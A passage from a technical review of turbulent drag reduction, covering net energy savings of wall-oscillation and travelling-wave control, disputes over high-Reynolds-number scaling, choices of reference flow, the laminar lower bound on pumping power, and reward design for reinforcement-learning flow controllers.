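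With Blasius friction, 3% more flow from 90% of the power means the wall lowered Cf by about 17% at a given speed. In general, the flow rate rises only if the percentage cut in Cf exceeds the percentage of the power the device takes. S at constant flow rate is positive under the same condition, so the two tests agree on whether a device is worth running if its cut in Cf does not vary with speed.

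Hasegawa and colleagues also give an upper limit on the flow rate. Theoretical arguments suggest that no control can push more fluid through the channel than a laminar flow with the same total power. The uncontrolled turbulent flow carried 49% of that amount, and the best oscillating wall closed only about 3% of the gap to that limit. The 90/10 split applies to this one device at this low Reynolds number, and a better device would have a different optimum.

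### Which power to count

Most of the figures for control power above assume ideal devices. A real actuator that turns a fraction η of its electrical power into useful work on the fluid draws P_in/η, so it saves energy only if η is greater than 1/G, where G is the gain. The best travelling wave at a friction Reynolds number of 200 needs an actuator that is at least 19% efficient, and the best one at 1,000 needs 26%. The best surface wave needs about 38%. The slower oscillating wall in the table needs about 80%, so ordinary losses would cancel its saving.

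These thresholds leave out losses in the pump. A pump that is 70% efficient draws 1.43 watts of electricity for each watt it delivers to the fluid, so reducing the pumping power by one watt saves 1.43 watts of electricity. A study that compares an actuator's measured electrical power with ideal pumping power therefore includes the actuator's losses but not the pump's, which makes the actuator look worse than it is. Conversely, the actuator looks better than it is if its ideal power is compared with the pump's electrical power.

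Energy recovery matters even more. During a quarter of each cycle, the fluid in the Stokes layer pushes the oscillating wall along instead of resisting it. The formula for P_in subtracts this energy from the power the device uses. An actuator that cannot recover it would need about 7% more power than the formula gives. Albers and colleagues likewise add up force times wall speed over the whole surface, so places where pressure helps the surface move reduce the total.

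Much more power goes into accelerating the wall itself. In the ideal calculation this adds nothing to the total, because the energy spent on speeding up the wall comes back when the wall slows down. For an aluminium skin one millimetre thick, sliding back and forth in air 25 times a second, the power needed would be more than 3,000 times the ideal viscous power if braking wasted all of the skin's kinetic energy. A spring that returned 99% of the energy would still leave a loss of about 30 times the ideal viscous power. An ideal S of 10 or 20% therefore describes the fluid and gives almost no information about whether a particular machine would save energy.

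Gatti and Quadrio mention experiments with plasma actuators, which have no moving wall and use an electrical discharge to push the air near a surface. The Stokes-layer formula does not cover losses in the discharge or its power supply, so experimenters have to measure the electrical input. A developer's claim of very low power use should carry little weight until another laboratory has measured both the electrical input and the drag.

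The drag side of the calculation is also incomplete. Ripples increase the area that the fluid touches. In one of Albers and colleagues' cases, friction per unit area fell by 9%, but the surface area grew by 39%, so total drag rose by 26%. Zhang and colleagues found that friction rose above its uncontrolled value just downstream of a rapidly oscillating section. A net saving that covers only the moving section leaves out this increase. None of these values of S includes manufacture and maintenance, which Frohnapfel and colleagues want to include.

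### The dispute over high Reynolds numbers

The net savings above were obtained at friction Reynolds numbers of 1,000 or less, far below those of aircraft and long pipelines. Early studies assumed that the drag reduction, R, falls as a power of the Reynolds number. With the exponent that Quadrio and colleagues measured, R would fall from 58% at a friction Reynolds number of 200 to about 7% at one million, before subtracting any power used for actuation.

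Gatti and Quadrio argue that this power law has no physical basis. They start instead from the roughly fixed velocity increase described earlier, ΔU⁺ in wall units. At the same pressure gradient it gives

R = 1 − [U⁺/(U⁺ + ΔU⁺)]²

U⁺ grows slowly with the Reynolds number, so the fixed increase becomes a smaller fraction of it and R declines slowly. For waves with an amplitude of 12, measured in the wall units of the controlled flow, they expect the maximum R to fall from 34% at a friction Reynolds number of 1,000 to 23% at 100,000. A power-law decline with an exponent of 0.2 would give about 14% at 100,000.

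Actuation power also becomes a smaller share of pumping power as the Reynolds number rises. The power needed for a given motion stays the same in wall units, while U⁺ rises from 15.9 at a friction Reynolds number of 200 to 20 at 1,000, so the share falls by a fifth. Gatti therefore describes S as declining more slowly than R. For the waves with the best net saving at each Reynolds number, S did fall slightly less in percentage points (12, against 12.7 for R), but it fell more relative to its starting value (39%, against 33%).

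Extending the same reasoning to 100,000 gives the best wave an R of about 18% and an S of about 14%, still assuming a perfect actuator. Building one would be very hard, because for an airliner in cruise, a period of 100 wall units means more than ten thousand oscillations a second.

Marusic and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem with slow actuation aimed at the large eddies further from the wall, which account for more of the friction as the Reynolds number rises. Slow motion also takes less power. If each piece of wall travels a fixed distance, its speed is inversely proportional to the period T, and the ideal power required is proportional to T^(−5/2). Quadrupling the period therefore cuts the power by a factor of 32.

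Their slow wave had an amplitude of about 5 and a period of about 600 in wall units. If it is treated as a plain oscillating wall, driving it would take 4 to 5% of the uncontrolled friction power at a friction Reynolds number of 951, and about 3% at 12,800. They reported drag reductions of 1.6% and 13% at these Reynolds numbers, so S would go from a small loss to a saving of about 10%. But R is disputed, and if it instead fell from 1.6% as the Reynolds number rose, S would stay negative.

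*Turbulent skin-friction drag reduction via spanwise forcing at high Reynolds number* (Gatti, Quadrio and colleagues, 2025) reports the channel simulations mentioned earlier, in which R fell steadily whatever the wave settings. Gatti's slides compare the simulations directly with a later experiment by the Melbourne group at a friction Reynolds number of 6,000. For a wave with the same nominal settings, R was 6% in the experiment and 2.3% in the simulation, with an uncertainty of 1.1 points. The power needed to drive such a gentle wave would offset only about 1 point of the saving, leaving a net saving of about 5% based on the experiment and close to zero based on the simulation.

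Gatti and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation in the 2025 paper. The experiments used a boundary layer while the simulations used a channel, and the laboratory work may have had limitations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the first explanation by simulating a boundary layer over a long oscillating plate. With fast oscillation, R fell along the plate as the Reynolds number increased. With the slowest oscillation, which had a period of 600 wall units at the start of the moving section, R rose from 1.3% to 7.0%.

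Much of this rise is due to falling friction along the plate rather than to the large eddies. As friction falls, an oscillation with a fixed period in seconds becomes faster relative to the near-wall turbulence. By the end of the plate, the period had dropped from 600 to about 400 wall units, closer to the range that works best. When Zhang and colleagues compared points with the same local period, R still rose for periods above 350, but only slightly.

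S was negative in all the cases for which they calculated it. Moving the slow wall took around 30% of the friction power, far more than the 7% it saved at best. But they used an amplitude of 12, whereas Marusic and colleagues used 5. The power required grows with the square of the amplitude, so at an amplitude of 5 the wall would have needed only about 5%. R would probably have been lower too, so the wall might have saved nearly as much power as it used. The simulations show that this particular wall wastes power, but they are only weak evidence against slow actuation in general.

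The simulations also do not reach the conditions in dispute, because their friction Reynolds number stays below about 1,000, while the 13% drag reduction was obtained at 12,800. The evidence for a decline is strong for fast actuation, where channel and boundary-layer simulations agree. For slow actuation, the simulations give some support for a difference between boundary layers and channels, but they do not confirm the large increase that Marusic and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues suggest using short moving sections at different distances along the plate, which would separate the effect of the Reynolds number from that of the changing local period. Such a test would also need gentler wall motion, a much higher Reynolds number and, in a laboratory, a meter on the actuator's power supply to show whether slow actuation saves energy.

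## Choosing the reference flow

The drag reduction R and the net energy saving S both depend on the uncontrolled flow, and turning the device off does not fully define that flow. A gas can be hotter or colder, a liquid more or less viscous, and the air along a wing laminar or turbulent. Each of these differences changes the friction in the reference flow, and so changes R, even if the controlled flow stays the same.

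### Hot gas in a fast channel

Yao and Hussain (2019) simulated a channel with oscillating walls at Mach numbers (flow speed divided by the speed of sound) of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. They reported that the drag reduction R rose from 34.8% at Mach 0.3 to 47.1% at Mach 1.5, according to *Turbulent drag reduction with streamwise travelling waves in the compressible regime* (Gattere, Zanolini and colleagues, 2024). But the oscillation period also rose between these two cases, from 100 to 300 wall units, so the 12.3-point difference does not measure the effect of Mach number alone.

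Yao and Hussain ran these cases at a friction Reynolds number of 200, where a strong device can make the flow partly laminar again. Gattere and colleagues doubled the Reynolds number to avoid this. In their simulations, R at Mach 1.5 peaked at a period of 150 and then fell, whereas in the older data it kept rising up to 300. They attribute that rise to the flow becoming partly laminar. Their best R was 30.3% at Mach 0.3 and 35.9% at Mach 1.5, a gain of 5.6 percentage points.

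They then repeated every simulation with a different rule for the gas temperature. Under the usual rule, the walls stay at a fixed temperature, and friction heats the gas until the walls carry heat away as fast as friction produces it. At Mach 1.5, this leaves the gas in the middle of the uncontrolled channel about 39% hotter than the wall in absolute temperature. Under the alternative rule, the program also removes heat throughout the gas at each time step to keep the bulk temperature (the average weighted by mass flow) at a chosen value.

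Gattere and colleagues choose that value with the diabatic parameter,

Θ = (T_w − T_b)/(T_r − T_b)

where T_w is the wall temperature, T_b is the bulk temperature and T_r is the recovery temperature, which an insulated wall would reach in the same stream. An insulated wall has Θ = 1. They set Θ to 0.75 for every flow, which describes a wall somewhat cooler than an insulated one. When the temperature is free, the wall is colder than the gas and Θ is negative.

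With Θ fixed, the oscillating wall worked best at a period of 100 at all three Mach numbers, and its best R was nearly the same each time. The best wavelength for stationary waves also did not change with Θ fixed. With the temperature free, it became about three times as long between Mach 0.3 and Mach 1.5, and the best R rose from 40.4% to 47.1%. Optimising the wave for Mach 1.5 would therefore give a different wavelength under each rule.

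The uncontrolled flows also differ. At Mach 1.5, both rules gave a friction Reynolds number of about 390, but the bulk Reynolds number was 5,751 with the temperature free and about 50% higher, at 8,597, with Θ fixed. "The uncontrolled flow at Mach 1.5" can therefore refer to either of two flows.

Gattere and colleagues prefer to fix Θ because their main interest is aircraft, and the air next to a wing exchanges little heat with the surface. A channel with Θ = 0.75 has a temperature profile similar to that of the air next to a wing, whereas a channel with very cold walls is a poor model of it.

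The other reason is that temperature changes the effect of the control settings. Hot gas is less dense and more viscous, so if the temperature is free to vary, the effective frequency and amplitude for the eddies just above the wall differ at each Mach number. The device also heats the gas further, by an amount that depends on its settings. When Gattere and colleagues rescaled the settings with the density and viscosity ten wall units above the wall, most values of R matched those for incompressible flow. This is their best evidence that temperature causes most of the apparent benefit of higher speed.

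The free-temperature rule still describes some real systems better. Gas in a duct with cooled walls does heat up in this way, and Gattere and colleagues accept the rule for internal flows. No ordinary duct has a heat sink spread through the gas. Such a sink would also use power, and they found that it needs roughly as much as the wall motion. With this power included, the travelling waves they tested at a fixed wavelength used more energy than they saved at every frequency. They leave the sink's power out of the net savings because air around a wing would cool without a sink.

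That is reasonable for a wing, but it means the 18% net saving at Mach 1.5 does not apply to a duct. A duct with cold walls would get the larger saving of about 31%, assuming an ideal actuator. The dispute is therefore mostly about what causes the benefit and which application matters. The simulations support the claim that the waves work better when hot gas flows past a cold wall, but give much less support to the claim that speed itself helps.

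Yao and Hussain were also aware of the temperature problem, so they compared flows at the same semi-local Reynolds number, which uses the local density and viscosity. This brought their results for different Mach numbers closer together. The two groups therefore disagree less than their largest figures suggest.

*The aerodynamic performance of a transonic airfoil with spanwise forcing* (Berizzi, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) repeats the conclusion that compressibility hardly affects the power budget of the waves in a flat channel. Gatti and Quadrio co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

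A controlled wing can be compared with an uncontrolled one at the same angle to the air or at the same lift. In the wing section that Berizzi and colleagues simulated at Mach 0.7, a shock wave forms above the wing, and travelling waves on the upper surface move it backwards and increase the lift at a given angle. To compare the two wings at equal lift, Berizzi and colleagues reduced the angle of the controlled wing from 4° to 3.45°. Quadrio and co-workers had also used equal lift in 2022 when they estimated a 9% drag reduction for a whole aircraft. Equal lift is the right condition for estimating fuel use because an aircraft in level flight has to support a given weight. Comparing the wings at the same angle is more useful for studying how the waves move the shock.

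### Scaling by the old or the new friction velocity

A device that lowers friction at constant flow rate also lowers the friction velocity √(τ/ρ), so wall units can be based on either the uncontrolled or the controlled flow. Depending on the choice, the oscillating wall in the plot by Hasegawa and colleagues could appear to suppress the turbulence strongly or to leave it almost unchanged.

Suppose the wall reduces friction by 37%, as in Gatti and Quadrio's simulations. The friction velocity then falls by a factor of √0.63, or about 0.79. If the fluctuations in speed near the wall, in metres per second, fall by the same factor, they are 21% weaker when divided by the old friction velocity but unchanged when divided by the new one. Their energy, which depends on the square of their speed, falls by 37% when scaled with the old friction velocity and does not change when scaled with the new one.

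Using the new friction velocity changes the reference flow to an uncontrolled one with the same wall stress as the controlled flow. With Blasius friction, this reference flow would be about 23% slower. The old friction velocity works for measuring how much the turbulence in a particular channel has weakened, but the new one is better for finding out whether the moving wall has changed the turbulence in a way that a slower flow would not.

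Gattere and colleagues argue that early researchers studying the oscillating wall claimed a "disruption of turbulence" only because they compared flows at the same bulk velocity, at which the friction Reynolds number falls when the device works. This is a good objection to some claims about the mechanism, but it does not affect R, because the wall stress in newtons per square metre falls by 37% whichever units a researcher uses for the fluctuations.

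The choice also changes how the device is described. A wall with an amplitude of 12 and a period of 100 in the old units has an amplitude of about 15 and a period of 63 in the new ones. For given settings in wall units, the actuation power is proportional to the cube of the friction velocity. A reader who took values in the old units to be in the new ones would therefore estimate half the true power, and could mistake a net loss for a net saving.

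Berizzi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by marking quantities based on the uncontrolled friction velocity with a plus sign and those based on the actual one with an asterisk. Friction also varies along a wing, so they specify the measurement point, which is on the upper surface, 40% of the way from the front edge to the back.

### Pure solvent or a thicker fluid

Small amounts of a dissolved polymer can greatly reduce turbulent friction. *Turbulent drag reduction by polymer additives* (Xi, 2019) reports reductions of up to 80% and typical concentrations of tens to hundreds of parts per million. The long molecules interact with the turbulence, but they can also make the liquid more viscous.

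A very dilute solution has a viscosity indistinguishable from the pure solvent's, so the solvent is the obvious reference. A more concentrated solution is noticeably thicker at rest and thins as it flows faster past the wall. Researchers often compare it with a hypothetical Newtonian fluid, whose viscosity does not depend on how fast it is sheared, and give that fluid the viscosity the solution has at the wall. Xi explains that the aim is to count only the reduction in turbulent friction, not any due to thinning. The turbulence researcher John Lumley insisted on the pure solvent, which is a stricter test because its viscosity is at most equal to the solution's.

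If friction follows the Blasius law and the flow speed is fixed, friction in a Newtonian fluid is proportional to the fourth root of its viscosity. Choosing a reference fluid with twice the viscosity therefore raises the reference friction by about 19%.

| Solution | Viscosity at the wall (solvent = 1) | Friction (solvent = 1) | R against the solvent | R against a fluid of matched viscosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
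| Dilute | 1.1 | 0.52 | 48% | 49% |
| Concentrated | 2.0 | 0.55 | 45% | 54% |

The dilute solution has less friction, but the concentrated one has the higher R because each is compared with its own matched fluid. An optimiser that could adjust the concentration would gain some R just by thickening the liquid, because this also raises the friction of the reference.

The choice of reference fluid can also change the sign of R. If a solution is twice as viscous as the solvent and has 10% more friction, R is −10% against the solvent and about +7.5% against the matched fluid. A pipeline operator who added this polymer would need more pumping power.

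Lumley's reference is the right one for an operator, whose alternative to adding polymer is to pump the solvent alone. The matched fluid is hypothetical, but it is the better reference for a physicist who wants to separate the polymer's effect on turbulence from its effect on viscosity. It also requires measuring the solution's viscosity for each flow condition, because the viscosity depends on how fast the solution is sheared at the wall.

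### A smooth body with and without trip tape

Roughness normally makes a laminar boundary layer turn turbulent sooner, which increases drag. Yakeno, Okuizumi and colleagues (2026), in *DMR effect on drag reduction of a streamlined body*, tested whether very fine roughness could do the opposite. They used magnets to hold a slender body, about 1.07 metres long, in a wind tunnel so that no support disturbed the air. The first coating was glass beads about 40 to 50 micrometres across.

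On the bare, smooth body, the flow remained laminar over a range of speeds. At a Reynolds number of 1.8 million, based on the body's length, the drag coefficient was 0.00131, compared with 0.00139 in a simulation of laminar flow. When Yakeno and colleagues added the beads, drag began to rise at a lower speed than on the smooth body, so the coating was harmful relative to this reference.

They then fixed two rows of tape, 0.12 millimetres high, near the nose of both the smooth and the coated body. Engineers use such trip tape to trigger turbulence. With the tape in place, the beads delayed the rise in drag and reduced drag by up to 34.4%. In a second series, two sandblasted coatings moved the start of the rise from a Reynolds number of about 1.9 million to about 2.2 million. The largest drag reduction was 43.6%, at 2.25 million.

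At that Reynolds number, the flow over the smooth body was already well into the transition to turbulence, while the flow over the coated body had only just reached it. Yakeno and colleagues put the largest difference in drag coefficient at about 0.001. If that difference applies at the peak, the smooth body had a coefficient of roughly 0.0023 and the coated one roughly 0.0013. Combining their formula for laminar friction with the pressure drag from their simulations gives about 0.0012 for a fully laminar body at this speed.

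By this estimate, the coating removed nearly all the extra drag the tape had caused. The coating would have saved nothing compared with an untaped smooth body whose flow was still laminar. The 43.6% figure therefore depends almost entirely on the tape and on a speed at which the smooth body was losing its laminar flow but the coated body had mostly kept it. At lower speeds, where the flow over both bodies was laminar, their drag was almost the same.

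Yakeno and colleagues argue that the tape is justified because real surfaces meet disturbances that a very quiet wind tunnel lacks. This is a sensible reason to include some disturbance, and a coating that protects laminar flow against it could be valuable. But the result depends on how well the tape represents the disturbances on a particular aircraft, and these experiments did not test that.

The sandblasted coatings kept drag below that of the taped smooth body up to the highest Reynolds number, 3.6 million, so their benefit was not limited to the peak. The evidence for the glass beads is less clear because the main text describes higher drag than on the smooth body at high speed, while one figure caption describes a significant reduction.

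The two largest reductions also cannot be used to rank the coatings. The tape was 1 millimetre wide in the first series and 0.7 millimetres wide in the second, so the reference body changed along with the coating. Yakeno and colleagues did not test the sandblasted coatings without tape. Doing so at the same speeds would show whether these coatings also trigger turbulence when the air is otherwise undisturbed.

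### Laminar flow as a lower limit on power

The references so far all depend on a decision about the uncontrolled flow. For a straight duct, the laminar flow with the same flow rate is a more stable reference, because it sets a lower limit on the total power that the pump and the control device need. Bewley proved this in 2009 for a channel with blowing and suction at the walls. Fukagata, Sugiyama and Kasagi obtained the result for ducts more generally that same year in *On the lower bound of net driving power in controlled duct flows*.

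The idea of the proof is easiest to follow in a channel with flat walls. Average power input equals total dissipation, so the task is to find the smallest possible dissipation. Write the velocity as

**u** = **u**_L + **v**

where **u**_L is the laminar flow with the same flow rate and **v** is everything else. Since **u**_L already carries all the volume, **v** carries none on average.

Dissipation D depends on the squares of the velocity gradients, so expanding it gives the dissipation of each part plus a cross term that multiplies the gradients of one by those of the other. The laminar profile is a parabola, whose curvature is the same everywhere. Integrating by parts therefore reduces the cross term to two pieces. One is proportional to the volume that **v** carries, which is zero. The other is proportional to the streamwise speed of **v** at the wall. This is also zero if the device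 only blows and sucks at right angles to the wall, or only moves the wall from side to side. What remains is

D(**u**) = D(**u**_L) + D(**v**)

Dissipation cannot be negative, so any departure from the laminar flow raises the total above D(**u**_L). The power on the other side of the balance has to include everything the device gives the fluid, which for blowing and suction is the work done against pressure at the wall and the kinetic energy of the fluid passing through the wall.

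*A fundamental limit on energy savings in controlled channel flow* (Floryan, 2023) extends the limit to channels where a moving wall drives the flow, and to sideways wall motion. The limit therefore covers the oscillating walls and travelling waves discussed earlier.

Fukagata and colleagues found that their proof does not rule out a total power below the limit in a duct whose cross-section changes along its length, because one term in the power balance can have either sign there. *A fundamental limit on energy savings in controlled channel flow* also raises the possibility of beating the limit by combining blowing and suction with sideways wall motion. The cross term above still vanishes in that case, so any apparent saving would have to come from energy that crosses the wall with the fluid, and a complete account would include that energy.

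In a channel, laminar flow needs a fraction 3U⁺/Re_τ of the pumping power of turbulent flow at the same flow rate, where U⁺ is the turbulent flow's bulk velocity in wall units and Re_τ is its friction Reynolds number. At Re_τ = 200, U⁺ is 15.9 and the fraction is about 24%, so S cannot exceed 76%. At Re_τ = 1,000, the limit rises to 94%.

Using laminar flow as the reference still requires choosing what to hold constant. At a friction Reynolds number of 200, laminar flow carries about twice as much fluid as turbulent flow at the same power, but more than four times as much at the same pressure gradient.

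### Friction below the laminar value

In 2006 Min and colleagues simulated channel flow with waves of blowing and suction that travelled upstream along the walls, with no net flow through either wall. Friction in the simulations stayed below its laminar value, which appears to break the limit.

An identity that Hasegawa and colleagues quote shows how friction can fall this low. At constant flow rate,

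Cf = 6/Re_h + 3∫₀² (1 − y)⟨−u′v′⟩ dy

Here y is the distance from one wall divided by half the channel height, and Re_h is the Reynolds number based on that half-height. The fluctuations in speed along the channel and away from the wall, divided by the bulk velocity, are u′ and v′, and the angle brackets mark an average. The first term is the laminar friction. In ordinary turbulence the integral is positive, because eddies carry fast fluid towards the walls. The waves used by Min and colleagues made it negative, so the fluctuations pushed the stream forward.

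Such a push needs energy. Marusic, Joseph and Mahesh proved that a uniform flow across the channel cannot keep friction below the laminar value. For more general blowing and suction with no net flow, they derived a condition for sub-laminar friction based on the power of the control.

Hœpffner and Fukagata (2009) found that such waves move fluid even without a pressure gradient. Waves of blowing and suction drove it opposite to their own direction of travel, so waves that travel upstream push fluid downstream. Waves that deform the wall drove it in their own direction, much as the gut moves food. Hœpffner and Fukagata therefore describe both as pumping.

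Suppose a turbulent flow takes 100 watts to pump and the laminar flow with the same flow rate takes 24 watts. A wave that lowers the pump's power to 15 watts has an R of 85%, compared with 76% for making the flow laminar without a device. The friction is then below the laminar value, but the total power cannot fall below 24 watts, so the wall must supply at least 9.

A stronger wave could replace the pump and give an R of 100%. An even stronger wave would give an R above 100%, with the pressure gradient opposing the flow. An optimiser that maximises R without counting the power the device uses could therefore achieve a high R by moving the work of pumping from the pump to the wall.

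### Using the limit to check the accounts

The limit gives the least actuation power that a device can use for a given R. If S_max is the largest possible net saving, then at constant flow rate

P_in/P₀ ≥ R − S_max

At a friction Reynolds number of 200, a device with an R of 90% must use at least 14% of the uncontrolled pumping power, and its gain cannot exceed 6.5. If a paper gave this R with an actuation power of 5%, a reader would know, without repeating the simulation, that something was wrong. The calculation might have left out the work done against pressure at the wall or compared two different flow rates, but the inequality does not show which.

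The test catches only large errors. The best net saving for the travelling waves at this Reynolds number was 31%, far below the maximum of 76%. That wave had an R of 38%, so the result would pass even if the actuation power were set to zero. The test becomes weaker at higher Reynolds numbers, where turbulent flow wastes a larger share of its power and S_max approaches 100%. It also does not account for losses in a real motor, and it assumes a Newtonian fluid of constant density and viscosity, so it does not apply to the polymer solutions or the hot gas discussed above.

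## Training a controller on a drag-reduction reward

Researchers can choose the baseline for a reported drag reduction after the experiment, but to train a controller by reinforcement learning they have to write the objective into the reward beforehand. The controller may exploit anything the reward leaves out.

Many of these studies use a blunt body, such as a cylinder, instead of a channel. Except at very low speeds, the flow behind a cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides. The vortices add drag by lowering the pressure behind the body, and they push the body from side to side. The drag coefficient C_D is the force along the stream and the lift coefficient C_L is the sideways force, each divided by ½ρU² and the body's frontal area. The controller usually drives two small jets on opposite sides of the body. One blows out as much fluid as the other sucks in, so together they add none.

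### From drag alone to net power

The simplest reward is the average drag with a minus sign:

r = −⟨C_D⟩

Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Neural Networks trained through Deep Reinforcement Learning discover control strategies*, were the first to train a neural network in this way to control a flow. With no term for lift in the reward, the network reduced drag by up to about 18%, but it did so by creating a large sideways force, which would be harmful in most applications. They called this "cheating" and added a penalty:

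r = −⟨C_D⟩ − 0.2|⟨C_L⟩|

The averages cover one cycle of vortex shedding. With this reward, C_D fell from 3.205 to 2.95, a drag reduction of 8%.

An 18% drag reduction would bring C_D down to about 2.63, which is 0.32 lower than the penalised controller achieved. Because the reward weights lift at 0.2, a mean lift coefficient of 1.6 would cancel that advantage, but a lopsided flow with less lift would still earn the higher reward.

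Neither formula contains a baseline. Many later studies add one, as Montalà, Font and colleagues (2024) do in *Towards Active Flow Control Strategies Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With the baseline term in bold, their reward is

r = **C_D0** − C_D − α|C_L|

where C_D0 is the drag coefficient of the uncontrolled flow and α is 0.3. The reward is now positive whenever the drag reduction outweighs the lift penalty, which makes training curves easier to read. If every episode (one training run, from start to reset) has the same length, the constant does not change which policy is best.

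During training, Montalà and colleagues' controller quickly achieved a large drag reduction. Because the reward also penalised lift, the controller then gave up a little of that reduction to lower the lift. By the end, drag was 9.3% lower and lift oscillations were 78% weaker than in the uncontrolled flow.

A penalty may still miss part of the problem. Jia and Xu (2026), in *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also started with a reward of this form. At Reynolds numbers of 300 and 400, with the jets in one particular position, their controller reduced drag substantially but left the lift oscillating. They then used

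r = **C_D0** − ⟨C_D⟩ − ω₁|⟨C_L⟩| − ω₂(σ_D + σ_L)

where ω₁ and ω₂ are weights, and σ_D and σ_L are the standard deviations of drag and lift over a shedding cycle. The last term is useful because lift can average zero over a cycle while the body shakes hard. With this reward, and with past sensor readings as an extra input, they reached drag reductions of 8 to 34% at Reynolds numbers from 100 to 400.

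An error in C_D0 does little harm during training because C_D0 is a constant, but it would change the reported percentage reduction. Suárez, Alcántara-Ávila and colleagues (2024), in *Active flow control for drag reduction through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, list values of C_D0 from 0.98 to 1.08 for an uncontrolled cylinder at a Reynolds number of 3,900. Their controller reduced drag by about 9%. Taking 9% off the highest value gives roughly the lowest, so comparing a controlled flow from one simulation with an uncontrolled flow from another could hide the whole effect.

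None of these rewards includes the cost of running the jets. Chatzimanolakis, Weber and Koumoutsakos (2023), in *Drag Reduction in Flows Past 2D and 3D Circular Cylinders*, fitted a cylinder with eight jets and penalised strong jets instead of lift:

r = −⟨C_D⟩ − (w/8)√(a₁² + … + a₈²)

Here a₁ to a₈ are the jet strengths as fractions of the maximum allowed. At a Reynolds number of 4,000, with jets limited to 15% of the cylinder's speed, drag fell by 33% without the penalty (w = 0) and by 32% with it (w = 0.1). With a limit of 10%, the reductions were 23% and 19%. At both limits, the penalty lowered the paper's "energy cost" by about 25%.

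That cost is the square-root expression above, averaged over time. It measures jet strength, not power, so it can't be subtracted from the power saved by reducing drag. The power in a jet grows with the cube of its speed, so if every jet became 25% slower, the power would fall by 58%.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by expressing everything as power:

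r = (**F₀** − F)U − P_jet

F is the drag force, F₀ is its average in the uncontrolled flow, U is the speed of the stream and P_jet is the power in the jets. P_jet is calculated as ρ|u|³ times the jet's area, summed over both jets, where u is the jet speed. The reward has no weight to tune, and dividing it by the uncontrolled drag power F₀U gives the net energy saving S. But the reward has no lift term, so a controller that deflected the wake sideways with weak jets would receive full credit for the lower drag.

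### Five controllers in one channel

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Reveals Energy-Efficient Control Strategies for Turbulent Drag Reduction* (Tonti and Vinuesa, 2026) shows how much the net saving can depend on the reward. Tonti and Vinuesa simulated a turbulent channel at a friction Reynolds number of 180 and a constant flow rate, with a solid wall at the bottom and a frictionless boundary at the top. The controllers respond to velocity fluctuations 15 wall units above the bottom wall by blowing and sucking fluid through it at speeds up to the friction velocity.

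Each controller uses one neural network for all the control points on the wall. Tonti and Vinuesa trained each network in a small channel with 256 control points, then tested it in a larger one with 2,048, using 50 starting flows that had not occurred in training. They compared four trained controllers with opposition control, the older feedback method.

The four trained controllers differ only in their reward. For one, the reward is the local wall stress with a minus sign. The other three use SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a neural network's prediction. An auxiliary network predicts some property of the flow a short time ahead, and the reward is

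r = −⟨|φ|⟩

where φ is the contribution of each point in the flow to that prediction, and the brackets average over the whole channel. The controller therefore earns more when no region of the flow matters much to the prediction. The predicted property is the velocity, the friction, or a combination of friction and wall pressure. None of the four rewards subtracts a baseline or an actuation cost.

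| Controller | R | Actuation cost | S | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, friction and pressure | 34.4% | 0.43% | 34.0% | 80 |
| SHAP, friction | 34.1% | 2.76% | 31.4% | 12 |
| SHAP, velocity | 33.2% | 3.02% | 30.2% | 11 |
| Wall stress | 31.9% | 5.90% | 26.1% | 5 |
| Opposition control | 23.1% | 0.15% | 22.9% | 154 |

The controller trained directly on wall stress beats opposition control by 8.9 points before actuation power is subtracted and by only 3.2 points after. The five controllers rank in the same order either way, so choosing by drag reduction alone would still select the one with the highest net saving. Ranking them by the gain G would move opposition control from last to first, because it uses so little power.

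The two best controllers differ by only 0.3 points in R, while each controller's R varies by about 2 points from one starting flow to another. Their net savings differ by 2.7 points, mostly because they use different amounts of energy for actuation.

Almost all of that energy goes into work against the pressure at the wall. The wall-stress controller blows and sucks close to its speed limit over large patches, regardless of the local pressure, and its reward does not penalise this. The best controller acts weakly, and mostly where the pressure is close to its average. Its actions also change more slowly, over about 5 wall time units, compared with 1 to 2 for the other trained controllers.

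Tonti and Vinuesa attribute this low power use to including wall pressure in the prediction, since the reward does not penalise power use. That fits their results, but unlike Xia and colleagues, they did not train a controller on net power, so their comparison does not show whether simply subtracting actuation power in the reward would have worked as well.

They also tried several weightings of friction against pressure and reported the best. Choosing the best weighting does not explain the lead, because S was at least 32.1% for every weighting, above the runner-up's 31.4%. Their calculation of the energy used for control is also fairly strict, because it counts the work done on the fluid without subtracting any energy the fluid returns. But it leaves out losses in the machinery that would drive the blowing and suction.

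### Four statements of one result

Set the friction of the uncontrolled flow to 100. Opposition control lowers it to 76.95, and the best trained controller lowers it to 65.56. All four of these statements are then true:

| Statement about the best controller | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| It has 34.4% less drag than the uncontrolled flow | 34.44/100 |
| Its drag reduction is 11.4 points greater than that of opposition control | 34.44 − 23.05 |
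| Its drag reduction is 49.4% larger than that of opposition control | 11.39/23.05 |
| It has 14.8% less drag than the opposition-controlled flow | 11.39/76.95 |

Tonti and Vinuesa give the first and third figures in their abstract. The new controller removes about a seventh of the drag that remains under opposition control, but a quick reader could take the increase of 49.41% "relative to opposition control" to mean that it removes half.

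The third figure also depends on how well the older method works. If opposition control had reduced drag by only 5%, the new controller's reduction would be almost seven times as large as that, even though its own drag would be the same. The fourth figure would rise only to 31%.

An operator with no control system needs the first figure or, better, the net saving of 34.0%. For an operator who already uses opposition control, the fourth figure is closest to what switching would achieve. Including the power used for actuation, switching would reduce total power by 14.4%.

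### When the choice of reward hardly matters

Xia and colleagues compared their power reward with a force reward that had the same form as Montalà and colleagues' and a lift weight of 0.2. They tested both on flow past a square body at a Reynolds number of 100, with a jet near each rear corner. Each reward was either averaged over the interval between control decisions or instantaneous. All four versions brought drag close to the level of a steady flow without vortex shedding, although the instantaneous ones left some unsteadiness when the sensors were on the body.

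This is because the best policy needs hardly any power. The steady flow already satisfies the equations of motion but is unstable, so the jets act strongly at first to stop the vortex shedding and then make only tiny corrections. When the sensors were in the wake, the jets settled at almost zero flow. Rabault and colleagues similarly found that small corrections were enough to maintain the new flow around their cylinder, but vortex shedding returned when they switched the jets off.

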